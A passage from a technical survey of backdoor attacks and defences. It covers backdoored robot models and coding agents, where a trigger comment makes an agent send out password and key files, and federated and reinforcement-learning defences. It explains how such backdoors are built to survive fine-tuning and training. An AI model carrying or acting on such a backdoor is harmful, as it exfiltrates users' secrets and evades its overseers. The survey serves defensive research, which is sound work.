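Developers also use transfer learning to train agents, such as vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. They pre-train the model on many tasks, and a user then fine-tunes it on recorded demonstrations for a particular robot. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presented INFUSE, a backdoor attack designed to survive this fine-tuning.

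The attacker first fine-tunes a clean model on several tasks and compares the weights before and after. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the part that produces movements and the part that reads the robot's own position. The attacker therefore trains the backdoor only into the stable parts, using an ordinary object such as a blue mug as the trigger. The principle is close to Neurotoxin's, but the attacker chooses whole components instead of individual weights.

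After fine-tuning on clean demonstrations, the average ASRs were:

| Test | BadVLA (an earlier attack) | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO simulator | 31.7% | 95.3% |
| SimplerEnv simulator | 39.4% | 91.7% |
| Real robot arm | 36.6% | 79.8% |

The tasks for the real arm were knocking an object over, covering one with a towel and putting one in a box. BadVLA's results are low partly because it assumes that the attacker can influence the user's fine-tuning, which was impossible here. The comparison still represents an attacker who publishes a model and has no further access to it.

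ASR has an unusual meaning in this study. It combines the damage done by the trigger with the model's ability to work normally without it:

$$\text{ASR} = \min\!\left(1,\ \left(1-\frac{\text{success with trigger}}{\text{clean model's success with trigger}}\right)\cdot\frac{\text{success without trigger}}{\text{clean model's success without trigger}}\right).$$

In one group of LIBERO tasks, the backdoored model succeeded in 94.0% of attempts without the trigger and 5.0% with it. A clean model succeeded in 95.5% either way, which shows that the mug used as the trigger was not a distraction. The attack success rate (ASR) is therefore $(1 - 5.0/95.5) \times (94.0/95.5) = 93.3\%$. But this formula measures how often the robot fails, not whether it made the movement the attacker had chosen.

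Zhou and colleagues claim that INFUSE survives "arbitrary user fine-tuning", but their users trained on clean demonstrations and did not train the robot further with rewards. A user who made larger changes to the image and language parts could get a different result.

### Coding agents after reinforcement learning

Zhan and colleagues tested a backdoor under clean reinforcement learning in language models that repair software. A trigger comment in a code file made the agent send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The user first fine-tuned each model for 3,000 updates on recorded solutions to programming tasks. The agent then trained for 150 steps by attempting new tasks itself, with a full reward for a working repair and a partial reward for one that resembled the correct solution.

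The researchers tested an ordinary backdoor and a strengthened version called PersistBD. To make the strengthened version, the attacker trains the backdoored model further before release, both to lower the backdoor loss and to bring its gradient closer to that of clean training. The attacker uses similar programming tasks but doesn't have the user's data. Both versions of the 7-billion-parameter model solved 9% of the test tasks by the end. Their ASRs were:

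| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after rewards | PersistBD, after fine-tuning | PersistBD, after rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

The ordinary backdoor had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% before the user started fine-tuning. Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning barely changed what was left. Each percentage comes from 100 triggered situations, so one percentage point is one situation.

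In some other tests, the ASR rose during reinforcement learning. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the agent's work, the ordinary backdoor's ASR in the largest model rose from 6% to 12%. In an earlier experiment where the attacker's and user's data partly overlapped, the 7-billion-parameter model's ASR rose from 51% to 70%. Zhan and colleagues don't know what caused these increases or whether they would happen again.

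Reinforcement learning also used a learning rate 100 times lower than fine-tuning and made one-twentieth as many updates. The backdoor may have survived mainly because the weights hardly changed. The share of tasks the largest model solved fell from 5.3% to 4.7% during reinforcement learning. Planting the backdoor had already cut the number of tasks that model solved from 101 to 20 out of 300, a drop a user would probably notice.

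Further fine-tuning on new data could still weaken the backdoor. After another 3,100 updates on the same recorded solutions, the ASR of the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model fell only from 20% to 17%. The researchers then switched to recordings new to the model, and after 3,100 more updates the ASR was 2%. When they instead continued training on the old recordings, the ASR was still 16%, though they tested only 800 more updates. The new recordings were of failed attempts at programming tasks, and the researchers did not establish that the agent remained useful after training on them.

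Zhan and colleagues cite two earlier studies with similar results. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), reinforcement learning made language-model agents better at their tasks but left the attack success rate essentially unchanged. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), backdoors that made a model write insecure code survived reinforcement learning intended to make it helpful, honest and harmless.

A plausible reason for this pattern is that a clean reward can discourage the attacker's action only if the agent takes that action during training. If the trigger never appears, the agent has no reason to take the action and so isn't penalised for it. Training can still change the backdoor indirectly through shared weights, and larger updates would change it more. The results for language models may therefore not hold for an agent that keeps learning a game or control task over millions of steps.

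### How survival differs between the settings

| | Federated learning | Transfer learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What clean training follows the attack? | Honest rounds, for as long as the system runs | The user's fine-tuning, once or several times | Often none, but sometimes fine-tuning or further rewards |
| What helps it survive? | A rare trigger, many malicious updates and weights that honest clients seldom change | Frozen or stable layers, and gradients that agree with clean training | No further training, or small changes to the weights |
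| Examples of remaining ASR | 17–53% after 100 rounds with a whole trigger (*SoK*) | 2–100% after two stages of fine-tuning (Cui and colleagues) | 7–76% in coding agents after fine-tuning and rewards (Zhan and colleagues) |

The settings can't be ranked by these percentages, because the amounts of clean training differ. In *SoK*'s CIFAR-10 experiment, a client had 500 images on average and trained on each twice per round, in batches of 64. That is about 16 local steps per round, or about 1,600 in sequence over 100 rounds, and ten clients' results were averaged after each round. Zhan and colleagues' users made 3,000 fine-tuning updates, each on only eight examples.

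Persistence also matters more to some attackers than to others. A malicious client that stays in a federated system can renew its backdoor each time the server selects it, often long before honest training would remove the backdoor. The publisher of a pre-trained model normally has one chance to insert a backdoor and must design it in advance to survive the user's training, which explains why so much of the work on durable backdoors concerns transfer learning. An attacker who poisons a reinforcement learning agent may not need durability, because users usually deploy the finished policy without further training, and the backdoor then lasts as long as the policy is in use.

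## What can a federated server do against backdoors?

A federated server cannot inspect the clients' data, but it decides how to combine their updates. It can limit the size of each update, discard suspicious ones, or repair the joint model afterwards. However, privacy protection may hide the individual updates, and honest clients with unusual data can look like attackers.

### How secure aggregation hides the updates

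An update can reveal a good deal about the data behind it. Secure aggregation therefore lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. In the protocol of *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), each pair of clients shares a random number, called a mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose that A and B share the mask 7, A and C share 4, and B and C share 3:

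| Client | True update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +7 + 4 | 13 |
| B | 5 | −7 + 3 | 1 |
| C | −1 | −4 − 3 | −8 |
| Sum | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The masks cancel, so the server gets the correct sum without learning any client's update. In practice, every weight has its own masks, and the arithmetic makes each masked number look random.

If B loses its connection, B's masks remain in the numbers from A and C. The clients therefore exchange pieces of their secrets in advance, so that the server can collect enough pieces from the remaining clients to remove the leftover masks. Marcedone, Kreuter and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, proved that the updates stay private whichever clients drop out.

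Secure aggregation doesn't stop a client from submitting a malicious update. If C sent −1,000 instead of −1, the server would see a strange sum but couldn't tell which client had caused it. Krum, FLTrust, FLAME and BackdoorIndicator, explained below, all require the server to examine each update individually. The server could run such checks on hidden updates using general-purpose cryptography, but Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues consider the overhead far too high (*RoFL*, 2021). The server can still test the joint model, add noise to it or repair it, because these steps need only the sum.

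### Proving that an update is within bounds

Secure aggregation hides each client's update from the server, which prevents ordinary norm clipping. In RoFL, each client therefore sends a zero-knowledge proof that its update meets a rule, without revealing anything else about the update. The rule can limit the update's total length or the change in any single weight. The proof must also show that the client's masks will cancel, because false masks would corrupt the sum. The server discards any update whose proof fails.

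Later protocols reduce the overhead. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) needs three exchanges of messages for each sum, while the best earlier protocol with the same protection needs 9 to 13 for 1,000 clients. Fewer exchanges save time because the server has to wait for slow phones in each one. *PRECAD* (2021) divides the check between two servers and reveals to them only whether an update passed. The two servers must not collude, and Ma and colleagues point out that real systems normally have only one server.

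*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that clients can also prove, with more computation, that they carried out a training step correctly. But an attacker can carry out every step correctly while training on poisoned data. Attackers can also get around a limit on update length in FedAvg, because it gives more weight to clients with more data. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, warn that malicious clients can lie about how much they have. The server therefore has to limit the weighted update or give all clients equal weight.

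### What a limit on length can stop

Sun and colleagues had found norm clipping effective, but Wang and colleagues had not. Lycklama and colleagues tested whether the rarity of the targeted inputs explains the difference. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 clients, with 30 clients per round, and CIFAR-10 photos divided among 100 clients, with 40 per round. One client in each round was malicious and adapted its attack to the clipping limit.

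A suitable limit changes during training, because honest clients' updates usually shrink as the model improves. Lycklama and colleagues set it at 1.5 times the median length that the clients reported. If five clients report lengths of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 50, the median is 1.4 and the limit is 2.1. The mean is about 11, and an attacker can change it as much as they like with one false report. The median stays useful if fewer than half of the reports are false.

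With this limit, an attack in a single round failed. An attacker who took part in every round also failed to make the model misread ordinary 7s or green cars, and the attack success rate (ASR) stayed below 10%. But with rare inputs, the same attacker reached an ASR of 50% after 75 rounds for European-style 7s and after 500 rounds for Southwest planes. Rarity therefore seems to explain much of the disagreement.

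An artificial trigger can turn a common input into a rare one. When Lycklama and colleagues added a pixel pattern to the ordinary targets, the attack success rate rose by more than 85 percentage points on digits and 25 on photos. Limiting the length of clients' updates therefore offers little protection against a persistent attacker who uses a BadNets-style patch.

The number of attackers matters too. The attack on ordinary 7s had almost no success when up to 6.6% of the clients in each round were malicious, but its ASR exceeded 50% when 26.7% were. Lycklama and colleagues still recommend a limit because a large phone network's server is unlikely to keep selecting the same attacker. A small group of hospitals doesn't have this protection.

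### Krum and the trimmed mean

If the server can see individual updates, it can replace the average with a rule that outliers affect less. Krum, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed in 2017, chooses the one update that is closest to its neighbours. If $n$ clients take part and the server expects at most $f$ attackers, the score of client $i$ is

$$s_i = \sum_{j\in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i-\Delta_j\rVert^2,$$

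where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to $\Delta_i$. The server applies the update with the lowest score. Its guarantee requires $n > 2f+2$, so attackers must be a minority. Multi-Krum averages several of the updates with the lowest scores.

The trimmed mean, which Yin, Chen and colleagues analysed in 2018, removes a fixed number of the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. The server has to remove at least as many values from each end as there are attackers, so this rule also needs an honest majority.

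Suppose five clients send updates to a single weight, and the server allows for one attacker. Krum then adds up the squared distances to each update's two nearest neighbours:

| Client | Update | Krum score | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, unusual data | −2.0 | 17.41 | removes it |
| Honest | 0.9 | 0.10 | keeps it |
| Honest | 1.0 | 0.05 | keeps it |
| Honest | 1.2 | 0.13 | keeps it |
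| Attacker | 10.0 | 158.44 | removes it |

The plain average is 2.22. Krum chooses 1.0, and the trimmed mean is about 1.03. Both rules exclude the attacker, but they also exclude the honest client with unusual data. The average of all four honest clients is only 0.275, so the joint model will fit the excluded client's data less well than it should.

The attacker can also move its update closer to the majority. In a network with a million weights, two honest updates that differ by 0.01 in every weight are a distance of 10 apart. Changing 100 weights by 0.5 each moves an update by only 5, and those 100 weights may be enough for a backdoor. A malicious update can therefore be close to honest ones by Krum's measure even if it changes the model's behaviour a lot.

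In *FAROS*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, where it reduced the ASR of model replacement from 65.2% to 2.9%. But when the attacker also trained its model to stay close to the joint model, the ASR was higher with Multi-Krum (26.8%) than with plain FedAvg (13.9%). Hu and colleagues suggest that Multi-Krum selected the wrong updates. The attacker gains influence if Multi-Krum accepts a malicious update and rejects honest ones.

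### Comparing updates with the server's own

FLTrust (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) does not rely on the majority of clients. The server keeps a small clean dataset, trains on it in every round and obtains its own update, $\Delta_0$. It then gives each client a weight $c_k$ according to how closely the client's update points in the same direction:

$$c_k = \max\big(0,\ \cos(\Delta_k,\Delta_0)\big), \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_k c_k}\sum_k c_k\,\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}\,\Delta_k .$$

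The fraction gives every client's update the same length as the server's, so an attacker gains nothing by multiplying its update by 100. Suppose the server's update is $(1, 0)$:

| Client's update | Weight $c_k$ | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| (3, 4) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, 2) | 0 | (0, 1) |

The new joint update is $(0.85, 0.3)$. The server ignores the third client, although that client may be honest and have learned something missing from the server's data.

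In principle, FLTrust can work even if most clients are malicious, but it assumes that the server's dataset is clean and resembles the clients' data. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) and Hu and colleagues both object that such a dataset is often unavailable, since federated learning exists partly to avoid collecting data. An attacker who also trains on enough clean data can produce a backdoored update that points mostly in the right direction.

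*ByzSFL* (2025) adapts FLTrust to encrypted updates. Each client calculates its own weight and proves in zero knowledge that it did so correctly. This spreads the work among the clients, but they need the server's update for the calculation, so malicious clients would know exactly what the server compares them with.

### Clustering, clipping and noise

FLAME, which Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues presented in 2022, combines three steps:

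1. The server groups updates that point in similar directions. It keeps the largest group, which must contain more than half of the clients, and rejects the rest.
2. It shortens any accepted update that is longer than the median.
3. It averages the updates and adds random noise to the result, to weaken any backdoor that remains.

In FLAME, clustering can remove malicious updates that point in unusual directions, and clipping limits the size of those that remain. The server can then add less noise than it would need if noise were the only defence. FLAME assumes that honest clients form a majority in each round and that their updates are similar enough to form one cluster.

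Abacha and colleagues tested FLAME with 20 clients, four of them malicious, and unevenly divided data. The average ASR was below 2% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar photo dataset with 100 classes. But FLAME also rejected about 32% of the honest clients, or five of the 16. With the four attackers also removed, about 11 of the 20 clients remained, the smallest possible majority. On CIFAR-100, average clean accuracy was 56.8%, compared with 69.8% for FedAvg.

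Attackers can also adapt to FLAME. In *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (2023), Zhuang, Yu and colleagues made 10% of the clients malicious and confined the backdoor to the layers that mattered most for it. Depending on the model and data, Multi-Krum and FLAME accepted between 68% and 100% of the malicious updates.

### FedSurrogate

FedSurrogate is designed to reject fewer honest clients. In each round, the server finds the five layers in which the clients' updates differ most in direction. It clusters the clients using only those layers, because differences in other layers could hide the signs of a backdoor. In a second check, the server uses each client's record over several rounds to remove some trusted clients and readmit some suspects.

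The server still includes clients that remain under suspicion, but it replaces each one's five suspicious layers with those of the most similar trusted client and gives the result a weight of 0.3 in the average. Readmitted clients get a weight of 0.7.

In the main tests, all 20 clients took part in each of 100 rounds, and the four malicious ones poisoned 30% of their data. The figures below are averages over three attacks: a whole patch, a split patch and Neurotoxin. AlignIns is an earlier defence that compares the directions and signs of updates.

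| Defence | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: ASR | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | CIFAR-100: ASR | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 90.1% | 81.9% | 69.8% | 76.6% | – |
| FLAME | 83.3% | 1.8% | 56.8% | 0.3% | 32% |
| AlignIns | 87.6% | 60.7% | 65.4% | 0.2% | 6–42% |
| FedSurrogate | 87.7% | 1.8% | 66.7% | 0.2% | 2–9% |

FedSurrogate stopped the backdoors about as well as FLAME did, but reduced accuracy much less. How well a defence works can depend heavily on the clients' data. When Abacha and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 evenly among the clients, the attack success rate against AlignIns fell from 60.7% to 0.3%.

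FedSurrogate also kept the ASR below 2.6% against three attacks that targeted particular layers or imitated honest updates. Abacha and colleagues designed two of these attacks with full knowledge of the defence. However, FedSurrogate flagged 16.4% of honest clients on CIFAR-10 when tested against the attack of Zhuang and colleagues.

The defence failed before attackers became a majority. The attack success rate was below 1.6% with up to 35% malicious clients, but it rose to 15.3% at 40% and 74.9% at 45%. At 45%, nine of the 20 clients are malicious and 11 are honest. The clustering step requires a group of at least 11, so an all-honest group would have to include every honest client.

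This would matter more if the server picked clients at random, which it did not do in these tests. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random each round, at least four of the ten (40%) will be malicious in about 11% of rounds.

Two choices in the experiments may have made detection easier. Malicious clients trained for five passes over their data and honest ones for two, which could make their updates easier to tell apart. Abacha and colleagues also chose an important threshold by measuring how many malicious and honest clients it flagged on CIFAR-10, information that a real server lacks. They also contradict themselves about the second check. They write that honest clients should have high alignment scores, but their algorithm readmits suspects with low scores and removes trusted clients with unusually high ones.

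### FAROS

FAROS also groups similar updates, but first exaggerates the differences between them. It normalises each update and raises the size of every entry to a power. With a power of 2, entries of 0.6 and 0.1 become 0.36 and 0.01, so the larger is 36 times the smaller instead of six times. This can expose a backdoor that depends on a few large changes.

Scope, an earlier defence, uses a fixed power, while FAROS adjusts it in response to the clients' updates. FAROS raises the power when the updates are similar, since any attacker among them must be well hidden, and lowers it when they vary widely, to avoid penalising honest clients with unusual data. The server then finds a core group of clients with closely matching updates, averages those updates, and accepts a fixed number of clients whose updates are nearest to that average. FAROS assumes that most clients in each round are honest.

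Hu and colleagues used 200 clients with unevenly divided data and picked 20 per round. Their results table gives these ASRs:

| Attack | CIFAR-10: none / Scope / FAROS | EMNIST: none / Scope / FAROS |
|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | 65.2% / 1.6% / 0.5% | 95.7% / 5.7% / 1.8% |
| Replacement, kept close to the joint model | 13.9% / 4.6% / 3.4% | 53.2% / 4.8% / 2.2% |
| Rare inputs with limited updates | 63.7% / 5.1% / 2.7% | 88.4% / 16.1% / 3.8% |

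With FAROS, clean accuracy was 85.1–86.3% on CIFAR-10 and 98.4–98.8% on EMNIST. Without a defence, it was 85.2–88.2% and 98.6–99.1%.

FAROS's advantage over Scope is uncertain. For rare inputs on EMNIST, the paper's table gives ASRs of 16.1% for Scope and 3.8% for FAROS, but its text gives 6.1% and 5.8%. In a separate test of FAROS's components on CIFAR-10, Scope reduced the ASR of model replacement to 0.7%, almost the same as with FAROS. The paper also doesn't state what share of clients was malicious, but refers readers to the Scope study for such settings.

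Hu and colleagues report no false-positive rate either. FAROS accepts a fixed number of clients, so it rejects some honest ones whenever it excludes more clients than there are attackers.

### Testing the model for backdoor behaviour

BackdoorIndicator (Li and Dai, 2024) tests how each client's model behaves, whereas the defences above all examine the numbers in its update. Before a round, the server trains a harmless backdoor of its own into the joint model, using images unlike those in the real task. Ordinary training tends to erase this backdoor, but it tends to survive if a client trains in another backdoor with the same target label. After the round, the server uses its own images to test each returned model and rejects those that still give the planted answers.

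This works because both backdoors teach the model to link unusual inputs to a particular label. The server doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger, but its images have to cover the labels that an attacker might choose. The server tests each model separately, so it doesn't need an honest majority. The defence assumes that honest training erases the planted behaviour, whatever data a client has. An honest client that trains only briefly, or has few examples of some classes, might leave the behaviour in place and look malicious.

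### Hardening by honest clients

In FLIP (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022), most of the defence runs on honest clients. Each one uses trigger inversion, a search for a small pattern that makes the current model assign many different images to the same label. The client adds the pattern to some of its own images, keeps their correct labels and trains on them. If the pattern resembles the attacker's trigger, this training weakens the backdoor. When the finished model is in use, it also gives no answer if its confidence is low.

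FLIP works with secure aggregation because the server can use ordinary averaging. Honest clients need to take part often enough, and with enough influence, to undo the attacker's training. They also need images from several classes, since a client whose photos are nearly all of one class can't easily find a trigger that affects the other classes. The search for triggers works better on small, fixed patches than on rare inputs such as Southwest planes, which have no added pattern to find. It also takes a lot of computation, which may be a problem on phones.

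### What CRFL guarantees

CRFL (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) guarantees some of the model's predictions instead of trying to find the attacker. After each round, the server limits the length of the joint model's entire weight vector and adds random noise. To classify an input, it makes many noisy copies of the final model and takes their most common prediction. For some inputs, it can prove that this prediction would have been the same if the attacker had not poisoned the data, as long as the attacker's changes were small enough.

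To see why this works, imagine that clean training and poisoned training would produce weights a distance $d$ apart, and that the server adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to both. The probability of any particular answer can then differ between the two by at most

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $d = 0.1\sigma$, this is about 4 percentage points. If 70% of the noisy copies say "dog", an attack of this size can't change the majority. If $d = \sigma$, the difference can be 38 points, and the attack might succeed. CRFL uses a related calculation that follows the effect of the poisoned data through the later rounds. Honest rounds increase the guarantee, because the repeated limits and noise make the two models harder to tell apart.

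CRFL states its guarantee as a distance between the attacker's altered examples and the originals. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1, and turning four white is a change of size 2. The distance CRFL can certify shrinks when there are more malicious clients, or when they poison more of their data or enlarge their updates. Suppose the guarantee covers changes up to 0.5 when one attacker sends its update unscaled. If the attacker multiplies the update by 100, the guarantee covers changes only up to 0.005, far less than turning one pixel white.

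An operator has to assume limits on how many attackers there are and what they do. CRFL doesn't require clients to have similar data, since it compares two training runs with the same honest clients. However, its proof assumes a loss that changes smoothly with the data, and its experiments used logistic regression, a much simpler model than a deep network. Adding more noise strengthens the guarantee but lowers accuracy on clean data. CRFL works with secure aggregation because it changes only the joint model.

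### Repairing the model after training

If a backdoor is found after training, the server can try to remove it from the finished model. One method, pruning, deletes parts of the network that clean inputs rarely use. The server may have no clean data, so in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked the clients to rank the network's units by how active they were on local data. The server combines the rankings, removes the least active units and limits extreme weights. Malicious clients can submit false rankings, so this method again depends on honest clients outnumbering them. Pruning may also remove units that seem inactive to most clients but matter to a few with unusual data. Hu and colleagues warn that such repairs often reduce accuracy on the ordinary task.

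Removing one client's influence exactly is much harder, even if the server knows which client was malicious and has kept its updates. Imagine a model with a single weight, which starts at 0. In each honest round, the weight moves halfway to its correct value of 1:

| | Start | Attacker's round | First honest round | Second honest round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the attack | 0 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
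| Without the attack | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The attacker's update was +4. Subtracting it from the final weight gives −2.25, but the weight would have been 0.75 without the attack. The subtraction removes too much because the honest clients' updates had already corrected part of the attack, which they would not have done if it had never happened.

Wu, Zhu and Mitra (2022), in *Federated Unlearning with Knowledge Distillation*, subtract the attacker's stored updates from the model, then repair the resulting damage by training it to imitate the old model on unlabelled data that does not contain the trigger. This lets it relearn the ordinary task without relearning the backdoor. The server needs suitable data and a record of the attacker's updates, which it won't have if it used secure aggregation or discarded the updates.

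The safest alternative is to restore a copy of the model from before the attack and retrain it without the malicious client. That loses all later progress, and many of the original phones may no longer be available. The server also has to identify when the attack began and which client to exclude.

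## What can the user of a trained agent do?

A federated server can compare many clients' updates, but the user of a trained agent often has only the finished policy and perhaps a simulator to run it in. Researchers first tried defences designed for image classifiers, then developed others for agents. Some filter what the agent sees, some search for behaviour that makes it fail, and others monitor its actions while it is in use.

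### Why classifier defences carry over badly

Kiourti and colleagues considered three classifier defences when they presented TrojDRL. The first, spectral signatures, removes training examples that cause unusual activity in the network's last layer, then retrains the network. It requires the training data, which a user doesn't have if someone else trained the agent. Retraining is also a problem because game states have no labels to train on. If the agent instead learned again in the same environment, it might encounter more poisoned states.

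The second, activation clustering, assumes that a backdoored classifier chooses the target label either because the input belongs to that class or because it contains the trigger. The defender sorts the inputs with that label into two groups by the network activity they cause, and the poisoned inputs should form one group. But the Breakout agent chose the target action for two different reasons even on clean screens. When 10% of the sample was poisoned, the clean screens were split between the two groups, and the poisoned screens fell into one of them. With three groups, the poisoned screens did separate, but Kiourti and colleagues could tell only because they already knew which screens were poisoned. In the actual training data, only 0.025% of states were poisoned, which was too few to form a group.

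The third, Neural Cleanse, uses trigger inversion and needs no training data. It found a pattern close to the real trigger in an agent with a single target action, but it failed on the agent that acted at random when triggered, producing a different pattern for each of the game's four actions. This kind of trigger inversion looks for a change to a single input, so it isn't suited to a trigger made up of an opponent's moves over time.

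Even after finding a trigger, a user may fail to remove the backdoor. In *BehaviorGuard*'s tests, an agent repaired with Neural Cleanse scored 23 in Breakout when the trigger was present, compared with 33 without a defence. Its score without the trigger fell from 445 to 253. With STRIP, a classifier defence that flags abnormal responses to individual inputs, the score was 445 when the trigger was present. Some classifier defences can therefore work on agents if the trigger is a simple patch.

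### Projection onto clean states

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, leave the policy unchanged and filter its inputs. The user collects states from an environment without the trigger and finds the directions in which they vary. These directions span a "safe subspace". Before the policy sees a new state, the defence removes any part that lies outside this subspace. If $u_1,\dots,u_d$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span it, the projection is

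$$P(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} u_i u_i^{\top} s.$$

Suppose a state consists of two sensor readings that are always equal in clean runs. The clean states then lie on a diagonal line, and the projection replaces both readings with their average:

| True state | Change made by the trigger | Unfiltered state | State after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | (2, −2) | (5, 1) | (3, 3) |
| (3, 3) | (4, 0) | (7, 3) | (5, 5) |
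| (3, 3) | (2, 2) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |

The projection removes all of the first trigger, part of the second and none of the third. Removing part of the second may be enough to keep the backdoor inactive, but the agent then acts as if it were in the wrong state.

Bharti and colleagues assume that the trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace, like the first one in the table. They prove that the filtered policy's return is then within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, even with the trigger present, if the number of clean interactions is of the order of

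$$\frac{D}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $D$ is the number of values in a state and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Halving the permitted loss requires four times as many interactions, and raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 requires 10,000 times as many. With $D = 20{,}000$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the expression comes to 2 trillion, although the guarantee leaves out a constant factor that could change this a lot. Good results from a few thousand clean states are therefore experimental evidence, and the guarantee may not cover them.

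Natural triggers are a problem for this defence because they can occur in clean states. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* tested projection in Breakout with 32,768 clean samples. Projection onto a safe subspace of 20,000 dimensions removed a simple trigger and preserved the agent's performance. But a trigger that fitted the game's normal appearance lay inside the safe subspace, and changing the number of dimensions did not help. The paper instead proposes looking for unusual activity in the policy's neurons. This requires access to the weights, and it detects the backdoor but does not correct the agent's actions.

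Two later comparisons disagree about how much projection harms normal play. In *BehaviorGuard*, projection reduced the Breakout score without the trigger from 445 to 212. In *Plan2Cleanse*, the score fell only from 22.9 to 21.5, but *Plan2Cleanse* stopped each game after 550 steps, which may have hidden damage that builds up later. *BehaviorGuard* may have used too few clean states. Its timing test collected at most 20,000, from ten episodes of up to 2,000 steps each. If the score measurements used the same number, the estimated subspace may have left out parts of normal screens.

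The number of states needed probably depends on how complicated they are. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies projection to agents that control mobile phone networks. The user first runs the agent in a controlled test cell, where no attacker can introduce the trigger. The defence fully restored performance with as few as eight clean states. However, the study also assumes that the trigger lies outside the safe subspace.

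### PolicyCleanse

For agents that play against an opponent, *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposed training a second agent to find the trigger. The second agent plays against the suspect and receives the negative of the suspect's rewards, so it learns moves that make the suspect do badly. After 10 or 40 steps, depending on the game, it stands still for 50 steps. An agent without a backdoor should do well against an opponent that stands still, but one whose backdoor has been triggered keeps failing.

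In a race between simulated four-legged robots called ants, the defence flags the probing agent's moves if the suspect's losses during the waiting period exceed

$$T = \text{median} + 4 \times 1.4826 \times \text{MAD}.$$

The median loss comes from 500 runs against an idle opponent, and the MAD is the median distance of those runs' losses from that median. If the median loss is 10 and the MAD is 5, the threshold is about 40. For simulated humanoid robots, the defence checks whether the suspect agent falls over.

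A search's result depends on its random starting conditions, so the user runs several searches with different ones. Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each game and type of robot, and PolicyCleanse classified them all correctly. They report that three searches were enough, but that can't be true of every backdoor they tested, because in the hardest case only 11.6% of searches found a trigger. In that case, three independent searches would succeed about 31% of the time, and a user would need 25 searches for a 95% chance of finding a trigger.

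To repair the agent, the user takes the episodes in which it failed and looks for actions that would have earned a higher return. The agent then learns to imitate these corrected episodes, mixed with normal ones. This raised its win rate against the trigger by at least 3% more than the fine-tuning proposed with BACKDOORL. A search usually took a little over two hours, and the repair took nearly two more. The user needs a simulator that provides the agent's rewards, and must be able to change the agent's weights to repair it.

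PolicyCleanse is meant for backdoors that make the agent fail quickly and keep failing. It found triggers less often when the backdoor made the agent stand still or move at random. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to adaptive attackers, but they argue that adapting would make the attack weaker and easier to notice.

### BIRD and SHINE

BIRD (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) and SHINE (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) both try to reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the policy. BIRD also targets the neurons that respond to the backdoor. Neither method needs a description of the attack in advance. However, the user needs access to the weights, and both methods depend on the backdoor causing an abnormal loss of reward.

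They work well against TrojDRL, but much less well against some later attacks. Vyas and colleagues tested them on InfrectroRL, the attack that edits a policy's weights after training. The average returns with the trigger present were:

| Game | TrojDRL with BIRD | TrojDRL with SHINE | InfrectroRL with BIRD | InfrectroRL with SHINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.0 | 20.9 | −19.9 | −20.4 |
| Breakout | 275 | 330 | 17 | 5 |
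| Space Invaders | 548 | 545 | 264 | 190 |

Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so the InfrectroRL agents lost almost every point. Vyas and colleagues believe the defences failed because they focus on finding triggers in the input. The researchers were testing their own attack, but had no obvious reason to understate how well the defences worked against TrojDRL.

How well SHINE works is also disputed. *Plan2Cleanse* reports that SHINE's published results could not be reproduced, even after using the official code and writing to SHINE's first author. But in *BehaviorGuard*, SHINE had the highest score of any defence in two Atari games. Such differences may come from the training settings, and they make it risky to rely on the published figures without testing the repaired agent.

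### Plan2Cleanse

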